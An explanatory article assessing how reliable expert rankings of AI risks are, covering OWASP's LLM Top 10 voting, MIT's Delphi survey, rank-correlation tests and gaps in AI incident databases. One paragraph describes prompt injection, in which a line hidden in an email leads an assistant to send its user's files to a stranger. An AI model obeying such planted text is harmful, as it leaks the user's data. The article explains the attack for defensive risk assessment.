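# How reliable are crowdsourced expert rankings of AI risks?

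## Which expert rankings of AI risks exist, and how are they made?

An expert ranking of AI risks combines the judgments of many practitioners or researchers into an ordered list. Volunteer security groups, university teams and forecasting organisations produce these rankings, and companies and public agencies use them to decide which problems to fix first. The rankings matter most when an organisation cannot yet measure its losses from a new technology and has to rely on judgment to estimate them. The experts' judgments may reflect how often AI systems cause harm and how severe the harm is, but they may also reflect what the experts have recently been reading and arguing about.

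An incident is a recorded event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) reports that the AI Incident Database, a public collection, holds over 3,000 incidents. A software flaw reported before it does any damage is not by itself an incident. Frequency is the number of harmful events of one kind in a given period, severity is how much harm one event does, and expected harm is frequency multiplied by average severity. Suppose a chatbot error costs a company $1,000 and happens a thousand times a year, while a data theft costs $50 million and happens once in ten years. Ranking by frequency puts the error first, even though the theft has the higher expected harm, at $5 million a year against $1 million.

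### Why organisations rank risks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) points out in its AI Risk Management Framework that no organisation can work on every risk at once. In ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization advises managers to weigh each risk's impact by its likelihood and divide their effort in proportion to expected harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites both as the reason for ranking AI risks.

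Published rankings influence security budgets in several ways. Security teams use the best-known lists to test AI systems, choose safeguards and document risk for auditors and boards, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, a vendor's guide. Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* reported that when the US government released its 2024 ranking of dangerous software weaknesses, the country's cybersecurity agency urged organisations to use it in their security strategies and in procurement. Compliance staff need to fit any new list into the rules they already follow, so the most recent ranking of language model risks has an appendix that matches its ten entries to nine outside frameworks. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes this appendix as the ranking's most immediately useful structural change. A risk left off the list can therefore be left out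 of test plans, purchasing questionnaires and audits at the same time.

### The open vote: OWASP's list for language models

In an open practitioner vote, members of a professional community propose risks, write them up and vote on them. The main example is the Top 10 for LLM Applications from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes community-made lists of software risks. The list covers products that contain a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots.

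Steve Wilson, who founded the project behind the OWASP list of risks for language model applications, describes how the list began in an O'Reilly book chapter, *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*. In spring 2023 he collected research papers on the security of language models, summarised them with ChatGPT, and had it draft a top ten in the style of OWASP's older list for web applications. He sent the draft to Jeff Williams, who had written the original web list, without mentioning that ChatGPT had produced most of it, and Williams encouraged him.

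By OWASP's own account, the team behind the list it published that August had nearly 500 experts and over 125 active contributors, from AI companies, security firms, cloud providers, hardware makers and universities. They brainstormed for a month and wrote up 43 distinct threats. Several rounds of voting cut the 43 to ten, which OWASP called the "most critical" vulnerabilities. Sub-teams then reworked each entry and put it out for public review.

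Prompt injection took first place and has held it in every edition since. In this attack, someone writes text that a language model reads and obeys as an instruction. For example, an attacker might hide a line in an email telling an AI assistant to send its user's files to a stranger. When the user asks for a summary of the email, the assistant sends the files. Models receive instructions and data through a single channel, as Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo explained to ReversingLabs, so every defence reduces the chance of a successful attack but cannot eliminate it.

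The project began its next major edition, dated 2025, with a survey. More than 100 people answered, and data privacy stood out among their concerns, according to Mello in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM 2.0*. Wilson told Mello that he wanted to base the new list on data, as OWASP's other lists are, but that the standard public records of software flaws were a poor fit for language models. A developer can answer yes or no when asked whether a database is open to a classic injection attack. But every language model takes in untrusted text, so the developer has to ask how vulnerable it is, and to what.

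In April 2024, OWASP still planned to use data as well as members' votes. Members would vote on the old entries in April, propose new ones in May and June, vote on those, merge overlapping candidates in July, and hold a ranking vote alongside "data analysis" in August. In *Call for Data! Contribute Now to the Top 10 for LLM 2.0*, Guilherme Junior (2024) invited companies and researchers to submit datasets by the end of June. Whatever data they received, the project's leaders later described every edition before 2026 as a product of practitioners' judgment.

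The votes were informal. OWASP's June 2024 newsletter listed 34 candidates, told readers that "all of us need to vote", and described the choice as creating a new entry, updating an old one or ignoring the proposal. The July newsletter linked to the raw results and reported that prompt injection had received very high priority and that AI agents had risen in importance. By autumn, 12 candidates remained, and the October newsletter asked readers to choose their "Top 10 favorites" by 15 October.

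If voters took that last instruction literally, each ballot would give little information about how they rank the candidates. A voter who picks ten out of twelve reveals only which two to leave out, and the final order would have to come from how many people left out each one.

OWASP released the result in November 2024. The table sets it beside the first list, using the orders that Mello and Invicti report.

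| Rank, 2025 edition | Entry | What goes wrong | Rank in the first list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | The model obeys instructions planted in text it reads | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The model reveals confidential data | 6 |
| 3 | Supply chain | A component or model from outside is compromised | 5 |
| 4 | Data and model poisoning | Someone tampers with the training data or the model | 3 |
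| 5 | Improper output handling | Other software trusts the model's output unchecked | 2 |
| 6 | Excessive agency | The system has more permissions or autonomy than it needs | 8 |
| 7 | System prompt leakage | The developer's hidden instructions leak out | new |
| 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Attackers exploit the store of documents that the model searches | new |
| 9 | Misinformation | People or programs act on false output | 9, as overreliance |
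| 10 | Unbounded consumption | Heavy use exhausts the service or its budget | 4, as denial of service |

An open vote reflects the views of whoever chooses to take part. According to OWASP's November 2024 announcement, the project's community had more than 5,500 members and support from over 110 companies. The announcement also introduced eleven sponsors, several of which sell protection for AI systems, and the chief executive of one of them, Prompt Security, sat on the edition's core team. None of this shows that commercial interests changed the ranking. The effect of the members' profession is easier to see. Their job is to stop attackers, and a chatbot can give a confident wrong answer without being attacked. The security researcher rharang, in *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release*, called the misinformation entry acceptable in content but "not really strictly a security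 issue". A voter who agrees might rank misinformation low for that reason, however much harm it does.

The way a list divides risks into entries can also affect their ranks. rharang argued that the vector and embedding entry could be split among prompt injection, excessive agency and supply chain. Wilson has never minded such overlap. In a comment printed in OWASP's November 2024 newsletter, he said the document was meant to get people to think about the risks and was not a strict classification. That is a fair position for raising awareness, but overlap is more of a problem in a ranking, because a danger that spans three entries can split its support among them, and each then ranks lower than a single combined entry would.

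In December 2025, OWASP (2025) added a separate top ten for AI agents, systems that plan and take actions through software tools. Over 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed over more than a year, and a review board with members from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute evaluated the list. The announcement describes research, review and refinement but does not mention a vote. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) write in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that the team designed the entries in response to real incidents. They name an example for six of the ten entries but describe the other four, which include cascading failures and insecure communication between agents, only in general terms.

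The 2026 edition for language models was the first to combine the community's vote with incident records, though the vote still carried three-quarters of the weight.

### The recruited panel and the MIT list of 24 risks

A research team recruiting a panel decides whom to invite and what to ask, but first it needs a list of risks that does not favour one profession's concerns. This list usually comes from the AI Risk Repository, which Slattery and colleagues built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with partners elsewhere.

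To build a database of AI risks, researchers searched academic databases for published classifications, followed citations to and from them, and asked the people who wrote them what was missing. They copied each risk into the database as its source presented it. To sort the risks, they started with the existing classification that fitted best and changed its categories whenever a risk did not fit, until the scheme could hold the whole collection. The resulting scheme has seven domains divided into 24 types of risk. An earlier version of the database held 1,612 risks from 65 classifications, and Saeri and colleagues report 1,725 risks from 74 in a later version. The shares below come from the earlier version.

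| Domain | Risks within it | Share of catalogued risks |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups | 15% |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security flaws and attacks on AI systems | 12% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; loss of a shared reality | 4% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud and scams | 16% |
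| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance; loss of human agency | 7% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Power centralisation; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm | 19% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks | 26% |

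The MIT scheme is much broader than OWASP's. Most of OWASP's top ten would fall under just one of its 24 headings, security flaws and attacks. The MIT headings also overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. The MIT team filed each catalogued risk under the single closest heading.

Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 international experts about the 24 risks in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds (three in this study), see the group's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but the researchers state that it had no influence on the analysis. For each risk, the experts judged how probable different levels of harm were over the next five years, from 1 (negligible) to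 5 (catastrophic, for example more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses). They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as now, and once assuming that they adopt pragmatic safeguards. Separate questions covered who is most vulnerable, who is responsible, and how concerned the expert was overall.

Saeri and colleagues averaged the experts' probabilities and ranked the risks by mean severity, which readers can easily mistake for expected harm. For example, a risk that is certain to do "substantial" harm, the middle level (1 to 99 casualties), scores 3. A risk with a 60% chance of negligible harm and a 40% chance of catastrophe scores 2.6 (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5), so it ranks lower, although its expected toll is at least 400,000 deaths. The researchers also publish the probability of catastrophe next to the mean, which largely prevents this misreading. They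 caution that the figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

### The forecasting tournament

In a forecasting tournament, organisers ask subject experts and people with a record of good predictions for probabilities on precisely worded questions, each with a date by which the answer will be known. The organisers usually combine the answers by taking the median, the middle forecast. They can rank several dangers by asking the same question about each. For example, forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the chance that AI causes human extinction this century at roughly 3%, according to Saeri and colleagues.

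Tournaments are attractive because organisers can check how close each forecaster came once the forecast date passes. For forecasts of extinction by 2100, that check is decades away. These forecasts also don't help a company choose between fixing data leaks and fixing runaway costs this year.

### What "top risk" means

The "top" risks could mean the most frequent, the most severe, the most worrying or the most neglected. OWASP has described its list in several ways. The first edition listed the "most critical" vulnerabilities. While preparing the next edition, OWASP asked in its July newsletter which top risks "I should worry about" when deploying an application, asked for favourites in October without giving a criterion, and referred to urgent issues in November. It included two of the 2025 entries partly because members requested them: one answered calls for guidance on systems that look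 up documents before replying, and the other, system prompt leakage, covered an area with known exploits that the community had "highly requested". Requests for advice are a sensible reason to write about a risk, but they don't show that members expect it to do the most harm.

Readers then decide for themselves what a ranking means. The security company Synack, one of the sponsors, wrote in a post that the language model list covers the "most critical" vulnerabilities, and a few paragraphs later described OWASP's web list as the ten "most common". The Cloud Security Alliance republished the post as *How the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications Supports the AI Revolution* (2025).

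A risk's rank can depend heavily on what the ranking measures. Competitive dynamics, the danger that developers racing one another release unsafe systems, makes up about 1% of the risks in the MIT catalogue, and Slattery and colleagues describe it as underexplored, yet the 272 experts placed it among the five most severe. If a ballot doesn't name its criterion, two voters who agree on how common and how severe each harm is can still submit opposite rankings, because one puts the most common harms first and the other the most severe.

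## How can a risk ranking be tested?

A researcher tests a risk ranking by comparing it with a second ranking of the same risks, based on records of what happened. The researcher has to decide what the second ranking measures, even if the voters never decided what theirs measured, and this choice can completely change the result of the test.

### Two measures of agreement

Spearman's rho is a rank correlation, a number from -1 to 1 that says how closely two orderings agree. Identical orderings score 1, an ordering and its reverse score -1, and unrelated orderings score around 0. When there are no ties, the formula is:

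rho = 1 - 6 × sum(d²) / (n(n² - 1))

Here n is the number of risks, and d is the difference between a risk's ranks in the two orderings. Because the differences are squared, one large disagreement adds more to the sum than several small ones. A risk that is four places off adds 16, while four risks that are each one place off add 4 in total.

Suppose a security team votes on five risks and ranks them A, B, C, D, E. These invented figures describe a typical year:

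| Risk | Rank in the vote | Incidents a year | Rank by frequency | Mean loss | Expected harm a year | Rank by expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20 | 4 | $50,000 | $1,000,000 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 100 | 2 | $20,000 | $2,000,000 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 5 | $1,000,000 | $5,000,000 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 400 | 1 | $1,000 | $400,000 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 50 | 3 | $2,000 | $100,000 | 5 |

Against frequency, the squared differences are 9, 0, 4, 9 and 4, which add up to 26, so rho is 1 - 156/120, or -0.3. Against expected harm, they are 4, 0, 4, 0 and 0, which add up to 8, so rho is 1 - 48/120, or +0.6. The same vote fails the frequency test but passes the expected harm test. If the team meant to rank the risks by expected harm, the -0.3 doesn't show that the ranking is wrong.

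Even the 0.6 is weak evidence with so few risks. There are 120 ways to order five risks, and 21 of them score 0.6 or higher, so a random order would do at least as well about one time in six.

Top-k overlap counts how many of a list's top k entries are in the true top k. Spearman's rho gives every position equal weight, but readers of a long list usually look only at the first few results, as *Testing Interestingness Measures in Practice* (2016) points out. In the example, the vote's top three are A, B and C. Only B is among the three most frequent risks, but all three are among the three with the highest expected harm. The overlap ignores order within the top three, so the team gets full marks for expected harm even though C, the risk with the highest expected harm, is third. With k set to 1, the team would score zero on both tests.

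Two lists can also overlap heavily just because there were few candidates to choose from. Any two selections of ten from OWASP's twelve final candidates for 2025 share at least eight entries, so eight correct picks out of ten would be the worst possible result.

### How frequency and severity combine

Real security data can produce the same conflict between tests. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public catalogue of types of software flaw. Its maintainers use a formula to choose a top 25. In 2019 the formula multiplied the number of reported flaws of each type by their average severity score. *Measurements of the Most Significant Software Security Weaknesses* (Galhardo, Mell and colleagues, 2020) applied this formula to 17,308 flaws reported in 2019. The scores had a correlation of at least 0.97 with frequency but at most 0.25 with severity. The formula's top 20 contained exactly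 the 20 most frequent types, and only one of the ten most severe.

Frequency decides the order in this seemingly balanced formula, because a few types of flaw are extremely common and most are rare, while average severity scores vary little. Galhardo and colleagues compressed the frequency counts by taking their logarithm twice, which raised the correlation with severity to at least 0.66. SQL injection, an attack on databases, rose from sixth in the official ranking to first on their list of specific weaknesses. Cross-site scripting, a very common but milder flaw, had been second in the official ranking and dropped off their list.

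Whether that is an improvement depends on what the severity score represents. Mean losses in the five-risk example differ by a factor of 1,000, which a ten-point scale cannot express. Suppose the team replaced the dollar losses with severity scores of 10 for C, 8 for A, 7 for B, 5 for E and 4 for D. Multiplying these scores by the incident counts ranks the risks D, B, E, A, C, the same as their order by frequency, and the vote's rho falls from 0.6 to -0.3. Taking logarithms of the counts would give severity more influence, but the product would no longer estimate expected harm. Galhardo and colleagues acknowledge that no ground truth exists for how to combine frequency and severity.

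Frequency can mean how often programmers make a mistake or how often attackers exploit it. A count of reported flaws measures only the first, and attackers may never use most of those flaws. *Measuring the Exploitation of Weaknesses in the Wild* (2024) treats the number of flaws and the rate of exploitation as complementary measures. The two are strongly correlated, but the number of flaws is an accurate substitute for the rate of exploitation only for types with many reported flaws.

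### Why agreement among experts is not accuracy

Without incident data, researchers often check whether the experts agree with one another. Statisticians call this consistency reliability, and they call a measure valid if it measures what it is supposed to. If every voter ranks prompt injection first, the vote is perfectly reliable on that point, but it is valid as a ranking of harm only if prompt injection does the most harm.

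In an example from *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026), observers who define student engagement as raising a hand can agree almost perfectly about who is engaged, but all miss the students who are engaged but quiet. Similarly, security professionals who read the same reports and attend the same conferences could all overlook the same risks.

Two groups can each be reliable and still contradict each other. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compared an AI system's ratings with those of two human panels. The panels' average ratings had high reliabilities of 0.79 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect consistency. Yet the AI's ratings appeared strongly validated against one panel and uncorrelated with the other. The researchers could not determine from the high reliabilities which panel, if either, was right.

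Research on risk ranking has relied on consistency too. Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, had 218 risk managers rank the health and safety risks at a fictitious middle school. The managers ranked the risks as wholes and through a procedure based on each risk's separate attributes. The two rankings were reasonably consistent, which the researchers took as a sign that both captured an underlying idea of riskiness. This is useful evidence that the managers had stable opinions, but because the school was fictitious, those opinions could not be checked against later injuries.

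Agreement can also grow without any gain in accuracy. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* reports an experiment in which 144 people answered factual questions over five rounds, and some of them learned what others had estimated. The answers of those who did moved closer together, but their collective error did not shrink. A researcher who saw only the final answers might mistake their agreement for accuracy.

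### Close scores and unstable ranks

A published ranking doesn't show how far apart the entries scored. Suppose 100 voters each score two risks on a ten-point scale, and the averages are 7.3 and 7.1. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about two points, each average has a standard error of about 0.2 (2 divided by the square root of 100). Assuming the scores for the two risks are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.28, which is larger than the gap. Even if the true gap is 0.2, a new sample of 100 voters would reverse the order about one time in four.

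Rankings based on test scores are also uncertain. In the 2018 PISA mathematics test, an international comparison of students, the United Kingdom ranked 13th among OECD countries. *csranks* (2024), which describes software for measuring uncertainty in rankings, puts its true rank between 7th and 23rd, with about 95% confidence. Ranks near the top and bottom were more certain.

Incident data is just as unstable when events are rare. MITRE, the non-profit that maintains the CWE catalogue, also ranks weaknesses using only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. The weakness in 11th place in the 2025 data had four records. MITRE (2025) warns that a single record can change the ranks after the tenth, so it published only a top ten.

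Short tests are especially misleading for rare disasters. If a very costly data theft happens about once a decade, about nine in ten one-year records will contain no such theft, as will about 60% of five-year records. In those cases, voters who ranked it first for expected harm would appear to be wrong, although their judgment was sound.

One remedy is to publish a range of plausible ranks or to group entries whose order the data cannot determine. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) group the last four entries of OWASP's list without ordering them, although the published list numbers them from seven to ten.

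### Past, current and later data

The timing of the incident data determines what a match can show. Voters may already have seen past data, so a vote that matches last year's incidents may show only that they know the record. Someone who copied last year's incident table onto a ballot would score a rho of 1 without using any judgment. A poor match is also hard to interpret, because the voters may not have known the record or may have expected the next year to be different.

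Comparing a vote with incident data from the same period can show whether the vote works as a substitute for counting incidents. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, call this concurrent validity and give the example of a multiple-choice spelling test that replaces dictation. An AI risk survey could be a useful substitute if it took a week and a proper incident count took a year. But voters can still see news of current incidents before they vote.

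Only data from after a risk ranking is made can test how well it predicts. Cronbach and Meehl use the term predictive validity when researchers obtain the outcome some time after the test. For a risk ranking, researchers would need to fix the list, the definitions, the criterion and the end date before collecting any outcomes. If the experts give probabilities, researchers can also test calibration by comparing those probabilities with how often the events happen. Lambros and Wilson compared OWASP's 2026 vote with a snapshot of incidents already in public databases, so the comparison could not show whether the vote predicts future incidents.

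A test of prediction also needs a baseline. Last year's incident counts are an obvious choice, since they are easy to obtain and often change slowly. If the old counts predict the next year's order with a rho of 0.8 and the expert vote predicts it with a rho of 0.6, an organisation interested in frequency would do better to use the counts alone. The experts could still be useful if they identified the few risks that are about to rise.

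The outcome data may also be flawed. Cronbach and Meehl warn that a criterion is sometimes no more valid than the test it is used to check. In their example, a psychiatrist rates a patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter, which is hardly better evidence than the test score. Public incident records have a similar weakness because many incidents go unreported. FORRT's *Criterion validity*, an entry in a research-methods glossary, notes that random errors in either the test or the criterion usually lower the correlation between them. Shared errors can raise it. For example, if reporters write mostly about dramatic AI failures, and voters and database compilers both rely on those reports, the vote will match the record more closely than either matches actual harm.

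### What changes after the vote

Even later data does not give a clean test of a ranking, because attackers choose their targets. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, criticised the use of such formulas to set priorities for protection against terrorism. *Towards a Reconceptualisation of Cyber Risk* (2018) applies Cox's argument to computer security, claiming that a defender's estimate of the probability of an attack is largely meaningless because an attacker who sees a vigilant defender will go after someone else. This argument does not cover all AI risks, since some harms, such as a chatbot's wrong answers, can occur without an attacker choosing a target. For deliberate attacks, though, a ranking can become outdated because attackers have reacted to the defences it encouraged.

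Defenders also react to rankings, which are published to reduce the harms they list. *Performative Prediction* (2023) discusses forecasts that affect their own outcomes. If drivers avoid a road because of a predicted traffic jam, the jam may never form. Similarly, a top-ranked AI risk may cause few incidents because companies spent heavily on stopping it, not because the danger was low. This defence effect makes a useful warning look like a mistake.

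In an extreme case, no published order can match the incidents that follow. Suppose two risks would each cause 100 incidents a year without protection, and companies spend their whole budget on whichever one is listed first, cutting its incidents to 40. The risk listed second will then cause more incidents, so both possible lists score a rho of -1, even though either would prevent 60 incidents. A test would measure the list's value more fairly if it counted blocked attacks as well as successful ones, or compared companies that followed the list with similar companies that did not.

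Publishing a ranking can also raise the incident count, even if the danger stays the same. Once a risk appears on a well-known list, researchers may look for it and companies may start recording it under that name.

A ranking can also change because its category definitions change. When MITRE changed its method for the 2024 CWE Top 25, only three weaknesses kept their previous rank, according to MITRE's *2024 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2024). For the 2025 list, MITRE stopped converting every flaw to a simplified set of 130 categories. Some records were then counted under specific weaknesses instead of their broader parent categories, which MITRE (2025) gives as the likely reason that several broad entries dropped out of the top 25. Ranks can change in this way even if programmers make the same mistakes as before. To avoid mistaking such a change for a failed prediction, a tester has to sort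 later incidents by the definitions on the original ballot.

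## How complete is the record of AI incidents?

Most public records of AI incidents start as news stories. Researchers who want to compare an expert ranking with actual harm mainly use the AI Incident Database, MIT's AI Incident Tracker and a monitor from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The counts in these collections depend partly on how often AI systems cause harm, but also on what journalists cover and how each team turns articles into entries.

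### How the collections work

The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near misses as well as proven harms. Members of the public submit articles, and human editors group those about the same event under one incident number. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) reports 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read rather than searching for incidents. The database's incident numbers had reached 1,697 by September 2026. The AI Risk Repository's 2024 figure of over 3,000 incidents was probably a count of articles, since one 2026 snapshot held 1,405 incidents and 6,787 reports about them.

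The MIT tracker takes its incidents from this database. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, a language model sorts about 1,600 of them by type of risk, cause, severity and other features. Any event missing from the database is also missing from the tracker, so agreement between the two is not evidence that either is complete.

The OECD monitor is largely automated. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day, groups them into events and passes on those about AI. Language models then label each event as an incident (actual harm), a hazard (harm that could plausibly follow) or unrelated. Another model writes a summary and checks whether the event matches an existing entry.

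The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. Part of the gap comes from what the OECD accepts as an entry. That month's hazards included a forecast that Germany would lose 800,000 jobs over 15 years and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data centre parts. Duplicates also add to the total, because articles published more than four days after an event are likely to become a separate entry.

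Mengesha and colleagues found that these practices can greatly change a count. They searched the OECD monitor for US cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The search returned eight entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about general patterns, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

Editors have no agreed rule for some of these decisions. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) ask whether repeated failures of one model are one incident or many, and whether near misses should count. The AI Incident Database includes near misses, while the OECD classes potential harm as a hazard rather than an incident.

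### How much of the rise is news coverage?

The OECD's count of reported incidents rose from 92 a month in 2022 to 324 a month in 2025. But incidents have "gone down as a share of all AI news", according to the OECD monitor's front page. If that decline covers the same years, AI news grew faster than the incident count, and the growth in coverage could explain the entire rise. Harm may also have increased, since wider use of AI would produce both more news and more harm.

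The OECD used older machine learning techniques to identify incidents until November 2024, when it switched to language models and began relabelling earlier events. Until it has relabelled them all, some of the difference between 2022 and 2025 may also come from the switch.

Dividing by the volume of news removes one distortion, but the result still measures media attention. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. A theme can lose share because another became more newsworthy, even if its own incidents are as common as before. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says that public interest in AI brings more reports into the AI Incident Database, while individual failures attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. It says the second effect, which leads to under-reporting, is probably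 by far the larger.

### From harm to record in five steps

Mengesha and colleagues separate a raw count into three factors: how widely people use AI systems, how often harm occurs per use, and how likely anyone is to notice and report it. Splitting the second and third factors gives five steps:

recorded incidents = exposure × attempts × success rate × detection rate × reporting rate

Exposure is the number of opportunities for harm, such as the number of systems in use. Attempts are the number of attacks, or errors in the case of accidents, per opportunity per year. The success rate is the share of attempts that cause harm. The detection rate is the share of those harms that someone notices and traces to AI, and the reporting rate is the share of detected harms that are recorded in the database.

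Suppose a researcher compares two risks, using these invented figures for one year:

| Step | Data leaks from company assistants | Deepfake scams using public figures |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 10,000 assistants | 1,000 public figures |
| Attempts | 20 per assistant | 4 per public figure |
| Success rate | 1% | 10% |
| **Harmful events** | **2,000** | **400** |
| Detection rate | 10% | 80% |
| Reporting rate | 2% | 25% |
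| **Recorded incidents** | **4** | **80** |

Data leaks are five times as frequent as scams, but scams have 20 times as many records because 20% of scams are recorded, compared with 0.2% of data leaks. An expert who ranked data leaks first for frequency would be right but would look wrong when checked against the incident record. Strong defences can also keep a count low by reducing the share of attempts that succeed.

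Greater use of a technology can raise the number of incidents even as the risk per use falls. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles, so detection and reporting are unusually good. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 such incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that the vehicles' mileage rose from about 57 million to 187 million, so incidents per million miles fell by over 40%, from around 9.4 to 5.4.

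### Which harms reach the record

An event is most likely to enter a public database if it is sudden, dramatic and clearly the work of an AI system, and if the victim speaks English and is willing to talk. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. No single victim can afford to pursue the case, no journalist covers it, and the lender replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern.

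Deepfakes and fraud fit the first description well. TIME reported in January 2026 that deepfake video had been linked to more incidents since 2023 than autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added from May to July 2026. Scams and impersonation account for 27, political influence operations for 25, and economic harms such as unfair pricing and layoffs for only five. Scams and political misinformation also led Atherton's previous roundup, with 38 of 109 new incidents.

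Atherton, who edits the database, warns against using these groups to judge how often each kind of incident happens. After seeing reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election, he searched the local press for earlier cases. At least 14 of the 25 political incidents in the May to July batch concern Kosovo. Without them, political influence would drop from second place to a tie for sixth. His search improved coverage of a neglected country, but it also shows that one editor's choice of topic can change a ranking based on incident counts.

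Slow harms rarely produce an event that a journalist can report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, lists emotional dependence on chatbots and subtle persuasion among the harms that are probably under-counted. All its evidence came through third parties such as journalists, litigants and regulators, not from the children themselves.

Contained attacks are also largely missing. In Verizon's annual data on security breaches, confirmed breaches made up 87% of the recorded incidents at large financial firms in one year and 96% in the next. Mengesha and colleagues doubt that attackers succeed that often. They think it more likely that firms handle failed attacks internally and call in outside investigators only after a breach. Those investigators supply Verizon's data.

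Companies can keep successful attacks and costly errors quiet too. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose to US investors. When a company had not disclosed the relevant risk, the researchers could not tell whether the incident had cost the company nothing or the company had kept the cost to itself.

New reporting laws will fill few of these gaps. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to authorities, with deadlines of two to 15 days, but it doesn't require anyone to combine or publish the reports. California's law applies only to extreme events and a handful of leading AI developers, and it doesn't require public disclosure either.

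### What vulnerability databases record

Security researchers also have large vulnerability databases, such as the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. Each entry describes a software flaw, which versions have it and often how to fix it. A flaw can be listed even if nobody has exploited it, and it still has only one entry if criminals later use it against a thousand companies.

These databases also leave out harms that don't come from a software flaw. A fraudster who clones a voice may be using the product as designed, so there is nothing to patch. Counts of vulnerabilities can show where researchers are finding mistakes, but they overrepresent products that many researchers examine. Both limits matter for OWASP's 2026 comparison, because about 95% of the labelled records that Lambros and Wilson used came from vulnerability databases.

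### How accurate are the labels?

Until 2026, the MIT team relied on spot checks to correct the tracker's language model. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* reports a pilot test. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately classified ten incidents, then discussed their disagreements and settled on an answer key. Eight language models, including the one the tracker was using, classified the same incidents.

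The two reviewers' agreement on severity was only 0.31 on weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Several models did at least as well against the answer key, and they also matched the reviewers on the incident's cause and broad domain. Four of the eight models did worse than chance at assigning risk levels under the EU's AI Act. After the team clarified the instructions, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, equalled or beat the reviewers' level of agreement on every classification.

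For severity, this is an easy standard to meet. The comparison also favours the models, because the team scored them against an answer the reviewers had discussed, but scored the reviewers on their first attempts. The team refined its instructions on the same ten incidents it used for the final score. Each incident has one risk type, so ten incidents can cover at most ten of the tracker's 24 types. The pilot suggests that a good model can replace a human reviewer, but it can't show how many incidents the tracker has filed under the wrong risk.

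Models may do better on narrower questions. Mengesha and colleagues had a model and several people decide whether incidents matched a precise description, such as an injury involving an autonomous vehicle. Average agreement between the model and the people was 0.69 on one topic and 0.81 on the other, compared with 0.56 and 0.68 among the people. The researchers treat this as a basic check because each topic had only three or four human raters. The OECD describes its classification steps in detail on its methodology page but reports no accuracy test there.

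### Estimates of what is missing

According to the OECD's *AI Incidents* page, incidents reported in the media and academic publications are probably "only a small subset" of the total. Researchers can be more precise about a few harms for which other data exist.

In 2025 the FBI's online crime centre received about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud that mentioned AI, with losses of $632 million. Mengesha and colleagues' search of the AI Incident Database found 21 entries on deepfake investment scams for that year. Most victims probably never contacted the FBI. In surveys carried out between 2005 and 2017, only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation. If the same rate applied to the AI complaints, the 4,400 would represent about 92,000 victims. This estimate is rough because the surveys predate today's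 deepfakes and some victims never learn that AI was involved.

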